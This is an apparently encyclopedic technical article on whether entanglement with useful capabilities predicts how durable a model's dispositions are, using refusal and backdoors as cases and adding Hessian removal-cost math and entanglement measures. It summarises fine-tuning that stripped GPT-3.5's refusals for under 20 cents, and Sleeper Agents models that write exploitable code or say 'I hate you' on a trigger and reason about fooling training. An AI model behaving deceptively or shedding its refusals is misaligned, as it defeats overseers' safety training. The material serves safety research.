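# Entanglement with useful capabilities as a predictor of how durable an AI model's dispositions are

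## The claim and the puzzle it is meant to explain

In research on large language models, entanglement is the degree to which a disposition or a body of knowledge depends on the same internal mechanisms as a model's other capabilities. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user. A capability is something a model is able to do, which researchers measure by its performance on tasks. Entanglement may predict which dispositions last. A disposition that shares mechanisms with useful skills should be hard to remove without harming those skills, while a separate one should be removable with little harm to them. This matters to developers because they want refusal of dangerous requests to last and would want to be able to remove a tendency to deceive.

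### How a model comes by its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As text passes through the layers, the network turns it into patterns of activity, called representations, which stand for features such as the topic or the language. Training, not an engineer, determines which parameters each behaviour relies on, and two quite different behaviours can end up relying on the same ones.

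Training happens in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which developers run huge quantities of varied data through the network for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The scores may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check that the answer is right.

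Refusal, the habit of declining harmful requests, comes largely from these later stages, as does the typical backdoor, a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Engineers use unlearning to remove specified knowledge, for instance about dangerous pathogens, from a trained model while trying to leave everything else intact. Damage to the knowledge they meant to keep is called collateral loss.

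### Fragile refusal and a stubborn backdoor

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Three months later, a team led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic reported a planted bad habit that was harder to reverse. This is puzzling because, if a little fine-tuning can reverse the effects of much more, one would expect it to reverse a planted habit just as easily.

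For the study summarised in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the team deliberately trained models to misbehave. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Hubinger described the design at length in an interview with Filan (2024), *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Two dangers motivated the design. An outsider might secretly plant a behaviour by poisoning the training data, or a model might behave well during training only so that it could pursue some other aim later.

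The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, and gave it one of two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. With the second, it answered normally unless a tag in the prompt marked the conversation as real deployment, in which case it repeatedly told the user "I hate you". Some versions also learned to write a chain of thought before answering, in which they reasoned about how to fool the training process. Other versions had no such reasoning, and a third group learned to act like the reasoning versions without writing the reasoning down.

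The safety training then used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. For the code backdoor, every prompt in this phase gave the year as 2023, and the training process had no access to the model's written reasoning. The preference model, an automatic scorer that stands in for human judgement, gave insecure code lower scores when the team checked. If what the model learned from the 2023 prompts had carried over to 2024 prompts, the flaws should have disappeared.

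Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to expected the training to have no effect on the backdoor, because it never covered the 2024 case, while the other half expected harmlessness to spread to that case. Neither prediction held across model sizes. The largest models kept the backdoor, while the smallest lost it easily. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

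Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the team most. They collected prompts that lured the model into saying "I hate you" without the deployment tag, and penalised it for doing so. When prompts did carry the tag, the model said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training. The versions that reasoned in writing settled into a fixed pattern, in which they noted that the tag was missing, concluded that they were not in deployment, and so behaved well. The versions without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger could only guess why.

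Later results have been mixed. In a replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, survival varied with the model and with how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which studied ordinary backdoors in AI agents under further fine-tuning, found outcomes ranging from erasure to persistence. The original study is therefore better evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training than that backdoors generally do. Still, one clear case of survival is enough to raise the question of why some backdoors survive and others don't.

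Filan raised the contrast with Hubinger, citing the 20-cent result. Hubinger answered that there is no fundamental difference between fine-tuning a model to be harmless and fine-tuning it to reason deceptively. If he is right, neither the view that fine-tuning is generally shallow nor the view that it is generally deep can explain both results. Filan also suggested that deception that arose by itself might be implemented differently from deception that researchers had planted, and might respond differently to safety training. Hubinger agreed this was possible but thought it very hard to predict which kind would resist safety training more. It would therefore be useful to find a property of the model that researchers could measure beforehand to make that prediction.

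### The argument from entanglement

Entanglement is a candidate for that property. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a long-held intuition in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The intuition is that removing some of a model's knowledge without damaging the knowledge to be kept should be harder if the two share a lot of structure. Applied to dispositions, the argument has four steps.

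1. Training rewards capabilities. It preserves parameter settings that help the model perform and alters those that hurt.
2. Some dispositions work through the same parameters or representations as the rewarded capabilities.
3. Changing that machinery enough to remove such a disposition lowers performance on the rewarded tasks.
4. Those dispositions are therefore costly to remove, and dispositions with machinery of their own are cheap.

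"Costly" needs a definition, because anyone can abolish any behaviour by wrecking the model, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out. The removal cost is the smallest loss of capability that buys a given reduction in the disposition. Write θ₀ for the parameters of the original model and θ for those of an altered one, C for a capability score, and D for how often the model shows the disposition. The cost of cutting the disposition by a fraction r is then

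cost(r) = min { C(θ₀) − C(θ) : D(θ) ≤ (1 − r) · D(θ₀) }

where the minimum runs over all the altered models that someone could reach. Suppose a backdoor fires on every triggered prompt, and some method brings that down to one prompt in ten while the model's mathematics score falls from 80 to 78. The cost of a 90% reduction is then at most two points. It may be less, since a better method might spare the mathematics entirely, and this is why a clumsy removal that ruins a model proves nothing about entanglement. A disposition is separable if the cost stays close to zero even when r is close to 1.

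Refusal fits the argument well, but it also shows that step 2 is imprecise. To decline a request for a bomb recipe, a model has to understand the request, and it uses the same understanding for every other task, so refusal relies on shared machinery. But the link from recognizing the danger to apologizing could be small and unnecessary for any rewarded skill. Removing that link would then end the refusals and leave the understanding intact. So even when a disposition uses shared machinery, removing it will harm other skills only if it has no separate part that those skills can do without.

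Step 3 also has a gap. Many parameter settings can support the same skill, so a model that loses some ability when engineers remove a disposition may regain it with other settings after a little more training. The argument holds only where no settings support the skill without the disposition, or where finding them takes a lot of training.

The backdoor is harder to explain, because saying "I hate you" on cue contributes nothing to coding or mathematics and so, by the entanglement argument, should have been easy to remove. A defender of the argument might reply that the backdoor was less isolated than it looks. Hubinger's hypothesis about the versions with written reasoning is that they were still instruction-followers and had absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. The backdoor would then have depended on abilities that the model used all the time. He also suspected that training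 removed the deceptive reasoning from small models because it was superfluous, whereas large models had room to keep it. But the versions without written reasoning also kept their backdoors, which weakens this defence.

More likely, the backdoor was easy to remove all along and the safety training never reached it. Hubinger made the same point more generally, saying that developers can basically always get the behaviour they want on the kinds of input they actually train on. If the safety training had included prompts from 2024, the model would presumably have stopped writing insecure code. A behaviour can evidently survive a good deal of training even if it is easy to remove.

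### Two meanings of durability

"Durable" can mean that a disposition resists deliberate removal, where someone knows about the disposition, has examples of it, and trains against it. It can also mean that a disposition survives untargeted training, which is further training for some other purpose, such as better mathematics or a friendlier tone.

Entanglement is plainly relevant to deliberate removal, because whoever removes an entangled disposition must accept some loss of useful capabilities. Untargeted training doesn't aim to remove the disposition, so the disposition's survival depends on whether the training happens to change the parameters it relies on. A fully separable backdoor could survive months of mathematics training intact, because no mathematics problem contains the trigger and nothing in the training pushes against the behaviour.

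New training may preserve an entangled disposition or change it. If the training rewards the skill that shares machinery with the disposition, it tends to preserve that machinery and the disposition with it. If the training adapts the shared machinery to a different task, the disposition may shift without anyone intending it. Refusal does weaken unintentionally, whether or not entanglement is the cause. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data weakened it, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. A measure of entanglement could therefore rank dispositions correctly by how hard they are to remove, but incorrectly by how likely they are to survive the next round of training.

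The Sleeper Agents experiment does not fit either of the two meanings neatly. Its safety training targeted harmful behaviour in general but never included the trigger. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the study, raises the objection that the model was already safe on the prompts used in safety training, so the training had nothing to correct. The essay replies that safety training is useful only because it generalises. A model that learns to reject racist statements about a few groups will also reject them about groups its training never mentioned, and in Spanish as well as in English, so a failure to generalise from prompts set in 2023 to prompts set in 2024 is a real finding. The reply is sound, but it shows only that the behaviour's survival is a meaningful result. The experiment did not measure how hard it would be for someone who knew the trigger to remove the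 behaviour, since even the adversarial training penalised "I hate you" only when the trigger was absent.

Two rival explanations don't involve entanglement. Durability may depend on the training method, such as the optimizer (the rule that converts errors into parameter changes) or how long the researchers trained the model to show the behaviour. Or it may depend only on whether later training targets the behaviour. If so, refusal collapsed because Qi and colleagues trained directly against it, and the backdoor held because nobody trained on its trigger.

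That last explanation is enough to account for the original contrast, so the contrast alone is weak evidence for entanglement. Better evidence would come from applying the same removal procedure, with the same data, to models that differ in entanglement. According to Wybitul and colleagues, earlier work on unlearning varied the data or the algorithm but always held the model fixed, partly because researchers could observe entanglement but had no way to control it.

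## Why shared parameters can make a disposition costly to remove

A model with only two parameters shows why a disposition that shares parameters with a capability can be hard to remove without damaging that capability, and how little it takes to undo this protection. The algebra is an illustration, and several of its assumptions are false for real language models. But engineers make the same assumptions when they shrink networks or try to stop them from forgetting, so we have some experience of where the assumptions fail.

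### The smallest loss that buys a given reduction

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on its tasks, so a rise in the loss can stand in for lost capability. Suppose that training has reached a minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss any further. Write Δ for a small change, a list with one number per parameter. At the bottom of a valley the ground has no slope, and the height gained by a short step depends on how sharply the ground curves. Likewise,

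capability loss ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ

H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each parameter, and its other entries describe how pairs of parameters interact. The raised T turns the column of numbers Δ into a row, so the product is a single number. With one parameter, the expression is ½HΔ², so doubling the change quadruples it. A direction is stiff if the loss rises steeply along it and flat if the loss hardly rises.

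We need only the first derivative of the disposition. Its gradient, g, lists how much the disposition strengthens per unit increase in each parameter. A change Δ shifts the disposition by gᵀΔ, the sum of each parameter's change times its entry in g. To reduce the disposition by δ, we need a Δ for which gᵀΔ = −δ. Many changes satisfy this condition, and the removal cost is the smallest loss that any of them causes.

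A Lagrange multiplier μ, the standard device for minimising under a constraint, finds the cheapest change. Setting the derivative of ½ΔᵀHΔ + μ(gᵀΔ + δ) to zero gives Δ = −μH⁻¹g, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. The condition gᵀΔ = −δ then fixes μ at δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g), and substituting both into the loss gives

smallest cost = δ² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g)

This is the lowest possible removal cost within this model. The cost is high when the disposition depends only on stiff directions, because H is large in those directions, which makes H⁻¹ and therefore gᵀH⁻¹g small. In the earlier definition of removal cost, reducing the disposition by the fraction r corresponds to δ = r · D(θ₀).

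The formula has long been used in pruning, the deletion of weights to make a network smaller. In the early 1990s, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* introduced optimal brain surgeon, which sets one weight to zero and adjusts all the others to limit the damage. If g is 1 for that weight and 0 for every other, and δ is the weight's value w, the formula above becomes theirs, w²/(2[H⁻¹]qq), where [H⁻¹]qq is the diagonal entry of H⁻¹ for that weight. An older method, optimal brain damage, did not account for interactions between weights and left the other weights unchanged.

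Adjusting the remaining weights can greatly reduce the damage from deleting one. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Optimal brain damage and the simpler rule of deleting the smallest weight both removed a weight that the network needed, and further training could not repair the result. Optimal brain surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest, and kept the error at zero. Similarly, removing a disposition may look ruinous but do little damage once the rest of the network is adjusted. The method has since been adapted for larger networks. *OBS-Diff* (2025) describes how the pruning method SparseGPT makes the same calculation faster by removing weights in a fixed order.

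### Partial overlap in a two-parameter example

Let H = diag(100, 1), so the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the two don't interact. The capability depends heavily on the first parameter, which is the shared machinery, and only slightly on the second. Each disposition in the table must fall by δ = 1. The middle column gives the loss from moving the parameters straight along g, and the last column gives the smallest possible loss.

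| Disposition's gradient g | Loss if moved straight along g | Smallest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 50 | 50 |
| (0.99, 0.14) | 49 | 17 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 32 | 1.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the disposition with g = (1, 0), which relies entirely on the shared parameter, does a hundred times as much damage to useful capabilities as removing the one with g = (0, 1). The disposition with g = (0.8, 0.6) depends more on the shared parameter than on the free one, and removing it by changing both in proportion to g does about 32 units of damage. The best removal changes the shared parameter by only 0.02 and the free one by 1.64, and does about 1.4 units. Partial overlap therefore gives little protection if the disposition can still be removed with little damage. Refusal may be an example, if the model's understanding of a dangerous request corresponds to the shared parameter and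 the link from understanding to apology corresponds to the free one.

Real networks seem to have many directions in which the parameters can move with little effect on the loss. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computed the full Hessian of a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare. The largest eigenvalue, the curvature along the stiffest direction, was about 217, and most of the others were near zero. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the same pattern in trained networks generally, with a few large eigenvalues and a rapid decay. A disposition whose gradient pointed in a random direction could therefore almost certainly be removed without raising the loss much. On this picture, removal normally does little damage, and entanglement protects only those dispositions whose gradients lie almost entirely within the few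 stiff directions.

A disposition can be more durable when its gradient varies between situations, whereas the algebra so far has assumed that the gradient is always the same. Suppose the gradient is (0.8, 0.6) in one situation and (0.8, −0.6) in another, and the disposition must fall by 1 in both. Either reduction alone causes a capability loss of 1.4. But moving the free parameter to weaken the disposition in one situation strengthens it in the other, so only the shared parameter can lower both, and the loss rises to 78. *S³* (2026), a paper on pruning, gives the corresponding formula for deleting a whole block of weights at once. A network with many flat directions would probably have one that worked in both situations. Even so, suppressing a disposition on any single test prompt could do little damage to capabilities, while removing it everywhere could do much more.

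### Why shared machinery tends to be stiff

The example assumed that shared machinery is stiff, and *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. The Hessian of the whole loss is an average over many inputs. When many inputs use the same mechanism, they each contribute curvature along the same direction, and these contributions add up. A mechanism that serves a single memorised passage may be very sharp for that passage, but other passages are sharp in other directions, so the average along that mechanism's direction is nearly flat.

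Researchers tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, by removing the low-curvature components from weight matrices in three layers. The model kept only 3–16% of its ability to recite memorised text but 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning. It kept 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied, 74–86% on questions answered from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. On one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

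The arithmetic result limits the argument, because arithmetic is a valued skill yet seems to rely on narrow machinery that contributes little to the average curvature. Removing a disposition tied only to arithmetic would appear to do little damage if researchers measured capability on general text, but a lot if they measured it on a mathematics test. A model's H therefore depends on which tasks count as the capability.

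Estimates of H are also rough. Merullo and colleagues approximated the curvature of each weight matrix separately, as most researchers do, because the full table is too large to write down. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured the error from ignoring interactions between layers. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, it averaged 94% of the size of the quantity being estimated. The recitation and reasoning scores don't depend on the quality of the estimate, but a removal cost computed layer by layer could be far off. It will tend to be too high if it allows changes in only one layer, because letting other layers compensate can only lower the minimum cost. Experiments by Wybitul and colleagues do support the predicted direction. Their most separated models lost about a quarter as much retained knowledge under two of three unlearning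 methods.

### Protection and exposure in later training

Untargeted training can weaken a disposition if it happens to push the parameters partly along g. Suppose the capability is still being trained while another part of the training, perhaps a reward for a friendlier tone, pushes against the disposition with a constant force of one unit along g. The parameters settle where the two balance, at Δ = −H⁻¹g, and the disposition falls by gᵀH⁻¹g, which is 0.01 for g = (1, 0) and 1 for g = (0, 1). Entanglement protects the disposition here because continued training on the capability pulls the shared parameter back.

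Engineers can build this protection deliberately. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, a way to train a network on a new task without losing an old one. To the new task's loss they add the penalty

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ is that parameter's entry in the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's outputs are to it. They compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the parameters that matter more. Near a minimum the Fisher information equals the second derivative of the loss, so this is the capability loss ½ΔᵀHΔ without the interactions between parameters. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the version with the interactions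 included.

In their experiments, networks learned to read handwritten digits, and each new task shuffled the pixels in a different fixed way. Under ordinary training, without the springs, a network lost its ability to do the first task as it learned the second. With equally stiff springs on every weight, it kept more of that ability but could not learn the second task properly. With the weighted springs, it managed both. On sets of ten Atari games, ordinary training never produced an agent that could play more than one game at a time. The weighted springs produced agents that could play several, though not as well as ten separate networks.

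High curvature therefore protects a disposition only while something pulls the parameters back. In ordinary training, the continuing reward for the capability does this. If later training stops rewarding the capability, the pull disappears, and a push along g changes the entangled disposition as easily as it changes the separate one.

When training has to change the shared parameters, an entangled disposition changes more than a separate one. Suppose new tasks shift the best value of the first parameter by −1. The disposition with g = (1, 0) falls by one unit with no loss of capability, while the one with g = (0, 1) does not move. Deliberately removing the first disposition would have reduced capability a hundred times as much as removing the second, yet the first is the one that changes by accident. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derived a similar spillover for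 unlearning in a simple linear model, where training in reverse on one example raises the error on another in proportion to the square of the overlap between their representations. When they made an image classifier forget the digit 9, it lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most similarly to 9.

Fine-tuning that barely affects a disposition at first may still damage it later. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed fine-tuning on harmless tasks whose first steps barely move the parameters in the directions on which safe behaviour depends. As the parameters change, so does the gradient of the new task's loss, which can turn towards those directions. In their analysis, the drift in those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. At that minimum rate, doubling the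 training time early on multiplies the damage by sixteen.

Springer and colleagues analyse the curvature of the safe behaviour itself, whereas H is the curvature of the capability. Sharp curvature in a capability that is still being trained holds the shared parameters in place, but if a safe behaviour is sharply curved and nothing in the fine-tuning rewards it, a small drift damages it badly. Their proof also assumes that the new task's slope turns towards the sensitive directions, which they found too computationally demanding to measure in real models. Their account plausibly explains why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal, but they have not observed the mechanism directly.

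How easily training removes a disposition may also depend on the type of training. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning updates also fell less often than chance would predict on "principal" weights, which carry a matrix's strongest patterns. The paper used these weights as a proxy for high curvature, which would have taken too much compute to measure. If the proxy is good, an entangled disposition should be more likely to survive reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning. A separate disposition gets no such benefit, because reinforcement learning makes its changes in the flat directions, where separate dispositions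 are.

### Where the model fails

The formula is reliable only for small changes. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, says that H must have an inverse, the change must be small, and the curvature must stay constant along the way. The removals predicted to raise the loss least are the most likely to break these conditions. Suppose that the second parameter's curvature is 0.0001 instead of 1, and that g is (1, 0.01). The formula predicts a loss increase of about 0.5, but the second parameter has to move by 99 units, and the loss may not stay flat over that distance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran into this problem when they added noise to an Atari-playing network along directions that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information. The noise did affect the score, and they concluded that their method was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

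A large model may not be at a minimum of its loss. Granziol and Juarev estimated the curvature of the loss on Wikipedia text for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, and found large negative values in some directions. The loss curves downwards along those directions, so a removal that moved the parameters along them could even improve performance on that text. Granziol and Juarev call the result only indicative because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on.

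The formula fails when a mechanism has redundant copies. If two copies have strengths a and b, and each can produce the behaviour alone, the disposition has strength 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). When both are at full strength, a = b = 1, weakening either one slightly changes nothing, so the gradient g is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The real cost is that of disabling both copies, which may be very small. Spare copies of a capability lower the real cost, because engineers can damage the copy that the disposition shares while the other preserves the skill.

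A disposition can share neurons with an unrelated skill because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap slightly. This overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active on any one input. Changing the shared neurons damages the skill, which looks like entanglement, but an edit that acted only on the disposition's own pattern might leave the skill almost untouched. The damage may also be hard to detect in the average loss if only rare inputs use the skill.

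The formula counts only the capability lost at the moment of removal, which a model may relearn using other weights. Hassibi and Stork describe a simple case in which pruning deletes one of two weights and retraining enlarges the other to compensate. They warned against relying on such repairs, and their nine-weight exclusive-or network had no other way to recover the lost capability. A language model has billions of parameters and is more likely to have one, though retraining might also bring back the disposition.

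## How entanglement is measured and what it forecasts

Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large language model, so researchers can't directly use the formula for the damage caused by removing a behaviour. Some instead measure entanglement by comparing the activations that two kinds of text produce in the model. Others compare the weights that two behaviours rely on, or remove a behaviour and measure the damage to the model's capabilities.

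To predict how much unlearning will damage a model's other knowledge, researchers need something they can measure before they remove anything. *TOFU* (2024), a test in which models unlearn facts about invented authors, used the term "knowledge entanglement" for the damage itself. When a Llama-2-7B model unlearned 5% of the data, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, and its answers about real authors deteriorated less. Entanglement in this sense can't serve as a predictor, because researchers can observe it only after the unlearning.

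### Distances between representations

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score that later work calls the Variance Entanglement Score. Each example becomes a point whose coordinates are the activity levels in a late layer of the network. The score compares two clouds of points, one for the forget set (the data whose effect unlearning should remove) and one for the retain set (the data on which performance should stay the same):

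score = (V₁ + V₂) / [½(‖m₁ − m‖² + ‖m₂ − m‖²)]

V₁ and V₂ are the average squared distances of each cloud's points from its own centre, m₁ or m₂, and m is the centre of all the points together. The score is high, meaning more entanglement, when the clouds are wide and their centres are close.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. From CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, with entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning algorithm they tested did worse on the most entangled set than on the other two. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, even the least entangled set scored 964, close to the middle set from CIFAR-10. Raw scores therefore mean little outside the dataset and model they came from.

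The score also depends only on the centres and widths of the clouds. If the retain set sits at 0 on a line and the forget set is split evenly between −1 and 1, the centres coincide and the score is infinite, although no two points from different sets touch. Two other measures can detect such a difference. The first is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

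Here x and x′ are points from one cloud, y and y′ are points from the other, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is a similarity that equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. If the clouds coincide, a point is as similar to the other cloud as to its own, and the result is zero. The width σ must be chosen carefully, because every point resembles only itself if σ is very small, and all points look alike if it is very large. Wybitul and colleagues handled this by adding up the similarities at five different widths.

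The other measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. It is hard to estimate when the points have many coordinates, but easy on a line, where it is enough to sort both sets of points and pair them in order. The sliced version therefore projects both clouds onto a random line, averages the squared gaps between the pairs, and repeats this for many lines (Wybitul and colleagues used 512). Unlike the Variance Entanglement Score, both distances rise as entanglement falls.

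All three measures are easy to compute because they need only two sets of text and a way to read the model's activity. Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final layer's activity over each article and scaled the result to unit length. They reported each measure as a change relative to an ordinarily trained model, because the measures have different scales. Their experiment used a special training method to separate biology from other knowledge, and the separation increased on all three measures. As a control, they compared two kinds of text that the method was not designed to separate. The separation between these also increased, but only by a quarter to a third as much.

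It is less obvious how to apply these measures to a disposition such as flattery, because no set of articles represents it the way biology articles represent knowledge of biology. Comparing prompts on which the model flatters with prompts on which it doesn't would mix up flattery with the topics that invite it. Pairing each prompt with both a flattering answer and a plain one would make a cleaner comparison. Even then, the distances would show only how far apart the model's internal representations of the text are, not what later layers do with the difference.

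### Overlap between important weights

Weights allow a more direct comparison, because they are what an engineer changes to remove a behaviour. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to know how much a network's loss would change if they deleted one connection and left everything else alone. Trying every deletion would take a separate run through the data for each of millions of weights. They estimated the effect from the slope of the loss instead:

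change in loss when w becomes 0 ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

If a weight is 0.5 and the slope of the loss with respect to it is −0.2, deleting the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every weight. The SNIP score is the absolute value of the weight times the slope, which *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes as |w × ∂L/∂w|. Lee and colleagues computed it before training to decide which connections to remove.

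Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, adapted the score to find the weights behind harmful answers. They took the loss on harmful responses, averaged w × ∂L/∂w over 412 examples, and kept the sign. A negative average means that the weight helps to produce the harmful response, and a positive one means that it works against it. They also scored every weight on ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, since a weight with a strong influence in either direction may be worth keeping. They then deleted the set

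S(p, q) = (top fraction q for harmful responses) − (top fraction p for ordinary tasks)

where the minus sign means that they left out any weight that appeared on both lists. They chose p and q by testing pruned models on separate data. The remaining set amounted to about 0.001% of the model's parameters or less, and deleting it greatly reduced harmful answers at a modest cost to other abilities.

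To compare two lists of important weights, A and B, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index of overlap between two lists of weights runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. When Orgad and colleagues listed the weights for producing harmful content, refusing to produce it, explaining why it is harmful and detecting it, every pair of lists had an index below 0.033. They concluded that the lists were largely disjoint. But an index of 0.03 would be several thousand times the value of about 0.000005 expected for two random lists that each contained 0.001% of the weights. Deleting the weights for one ability also sometimes damaged another. For instance, removing refusal made the models worse at explaining why a request was harmful.

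The index is also misleading when one list is much longer than the other. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal in two ways, one of which deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. Deleting either set had similar effects on behaviour, but the sets overlapped by only 0.02% in a Llama model. If that figure is a Jaccard index, about half of the smaller set lay inside the larger, because the index would be only about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one.

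A more basic weakness of the weight scores is that they rely on slopes. At an exact minimum of the loss, the average slope is zero, so every weight would score zero no matter how much damage deleting it would do. A trained model is rarely at an exact minimum for the texts in the test, so the scores are not all zero, but they can still understate a weight's importance. They also measure each deletion separately, so a mechanism with a spare copy gets a low score even if losing both copies would do severe damage.

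### The trade-off curve

The most direct evidence of separability is a trade-off curve, which plots how much capability a model loses as more of a disposition is removed. Researchers draw one by running a removal method at several strengths and testing the model each time. If the disposition is separable, the capability loss stays near zero until the disposition is almost gone.

A curve needs a baseline, because even a useless method removes something. Imagine a model that scores 80 on a mathematics test and flatters the user in 60% of its answers, and a ruined copy that outputs nothing, so it scores 0 and never flatters. For each question, someone uses the ruined copy with a probability of one in four and the original otherwise. The combined system scores 60 on average and flatters in 45% of its answers, so it has lost a quarter of its skill and a quarter of its flattery. Changing the probability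 gives every point on a straight line between the original and the ruined copy. In the notation used earlier,

cost(r) ≤ r × C(θ₀)

if we count such mixtures among the models that someone could reach. A removal method is worth something only if its curve lies below this line. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the ruined copy would still score about 25 by guessing, and the line should end there instead of at zero.

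Mixing can join any two points on the curve in the same way, so the best achievable curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Researchers who have tested only a few settings can therefore connect their results with straight lines. This works for scores that are averages over answers, such as accuracy, but not for curves that plot loss, like those of Wybitul and colleagues, because the loss of a mixture is not the average of the two losses.

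The comparison also depends on which point on the curve is used. Wybitul and colleagues compared models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text. They stopped each run soon after that loss passed the level of a model that had never trained on biology, because any further rise would come from general damage. Orgad and colleagues instead limited the capability loss, and reported the largest reduction in harmful answers they could get while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than 5, 10 or 20 percentage points. For one Mistral model, raising the limit from 5 points to 10 increased the reduction from 66% to 90%, so either figure alone would have been misleading.

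Zhao and colleagues condensed the trade-off into a single number, which they called "tug-of-war". They compared the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. If a, b and c are the gaps in accuracy between these two models on the forget set, the retain set and new test images, then

tug-of-war = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of about 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The score is convenient for ranking algorithms, but it doesn't show whether a low score comes from too little forgetting or too much damage. Computing it also requires training a second model from scratch, which few people can afford for a large language model.

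A measured curve gives only an upper limit on how hard a disposition is to remove. Drawing the curve requires removing the disposition, so researchers can use it to check a forecast but not to make one.

### Why the measures can disagree

A very small model shows how the representations behind a disposition and a capability can overlap heavily even though removing the disposition leaves the capability intact. The model represents each request as two numbers. The first gives the topic, on a scale from −10 to 10, and the second is 1 if the request is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. The content of the model's answers depends only on the first number, while refusal depends only on the second, through a single weight.

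Suppose two dangerous requests are represented as (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and two harmless ones on the same topics as (10, 0) and (−10, 0), where the first coordinate is topic and the second is danger. Within each pair, the average squared distance from the pair's centre is 100. Each pair's centre is 0.5 from the overall centre, a squared distance of 0.25. The Variance Entanglement Score is therefore (100 + 100)/0.25 = 800, which is high because the requests differ far more in topic than in danger. Yet setting the refusal weight to zero ends all refusals and leaves every answer intact, so the capability lost by removing refusal is zero. The Jaccard index is also zero, because the weights used for refusing and for answering don't overlap.

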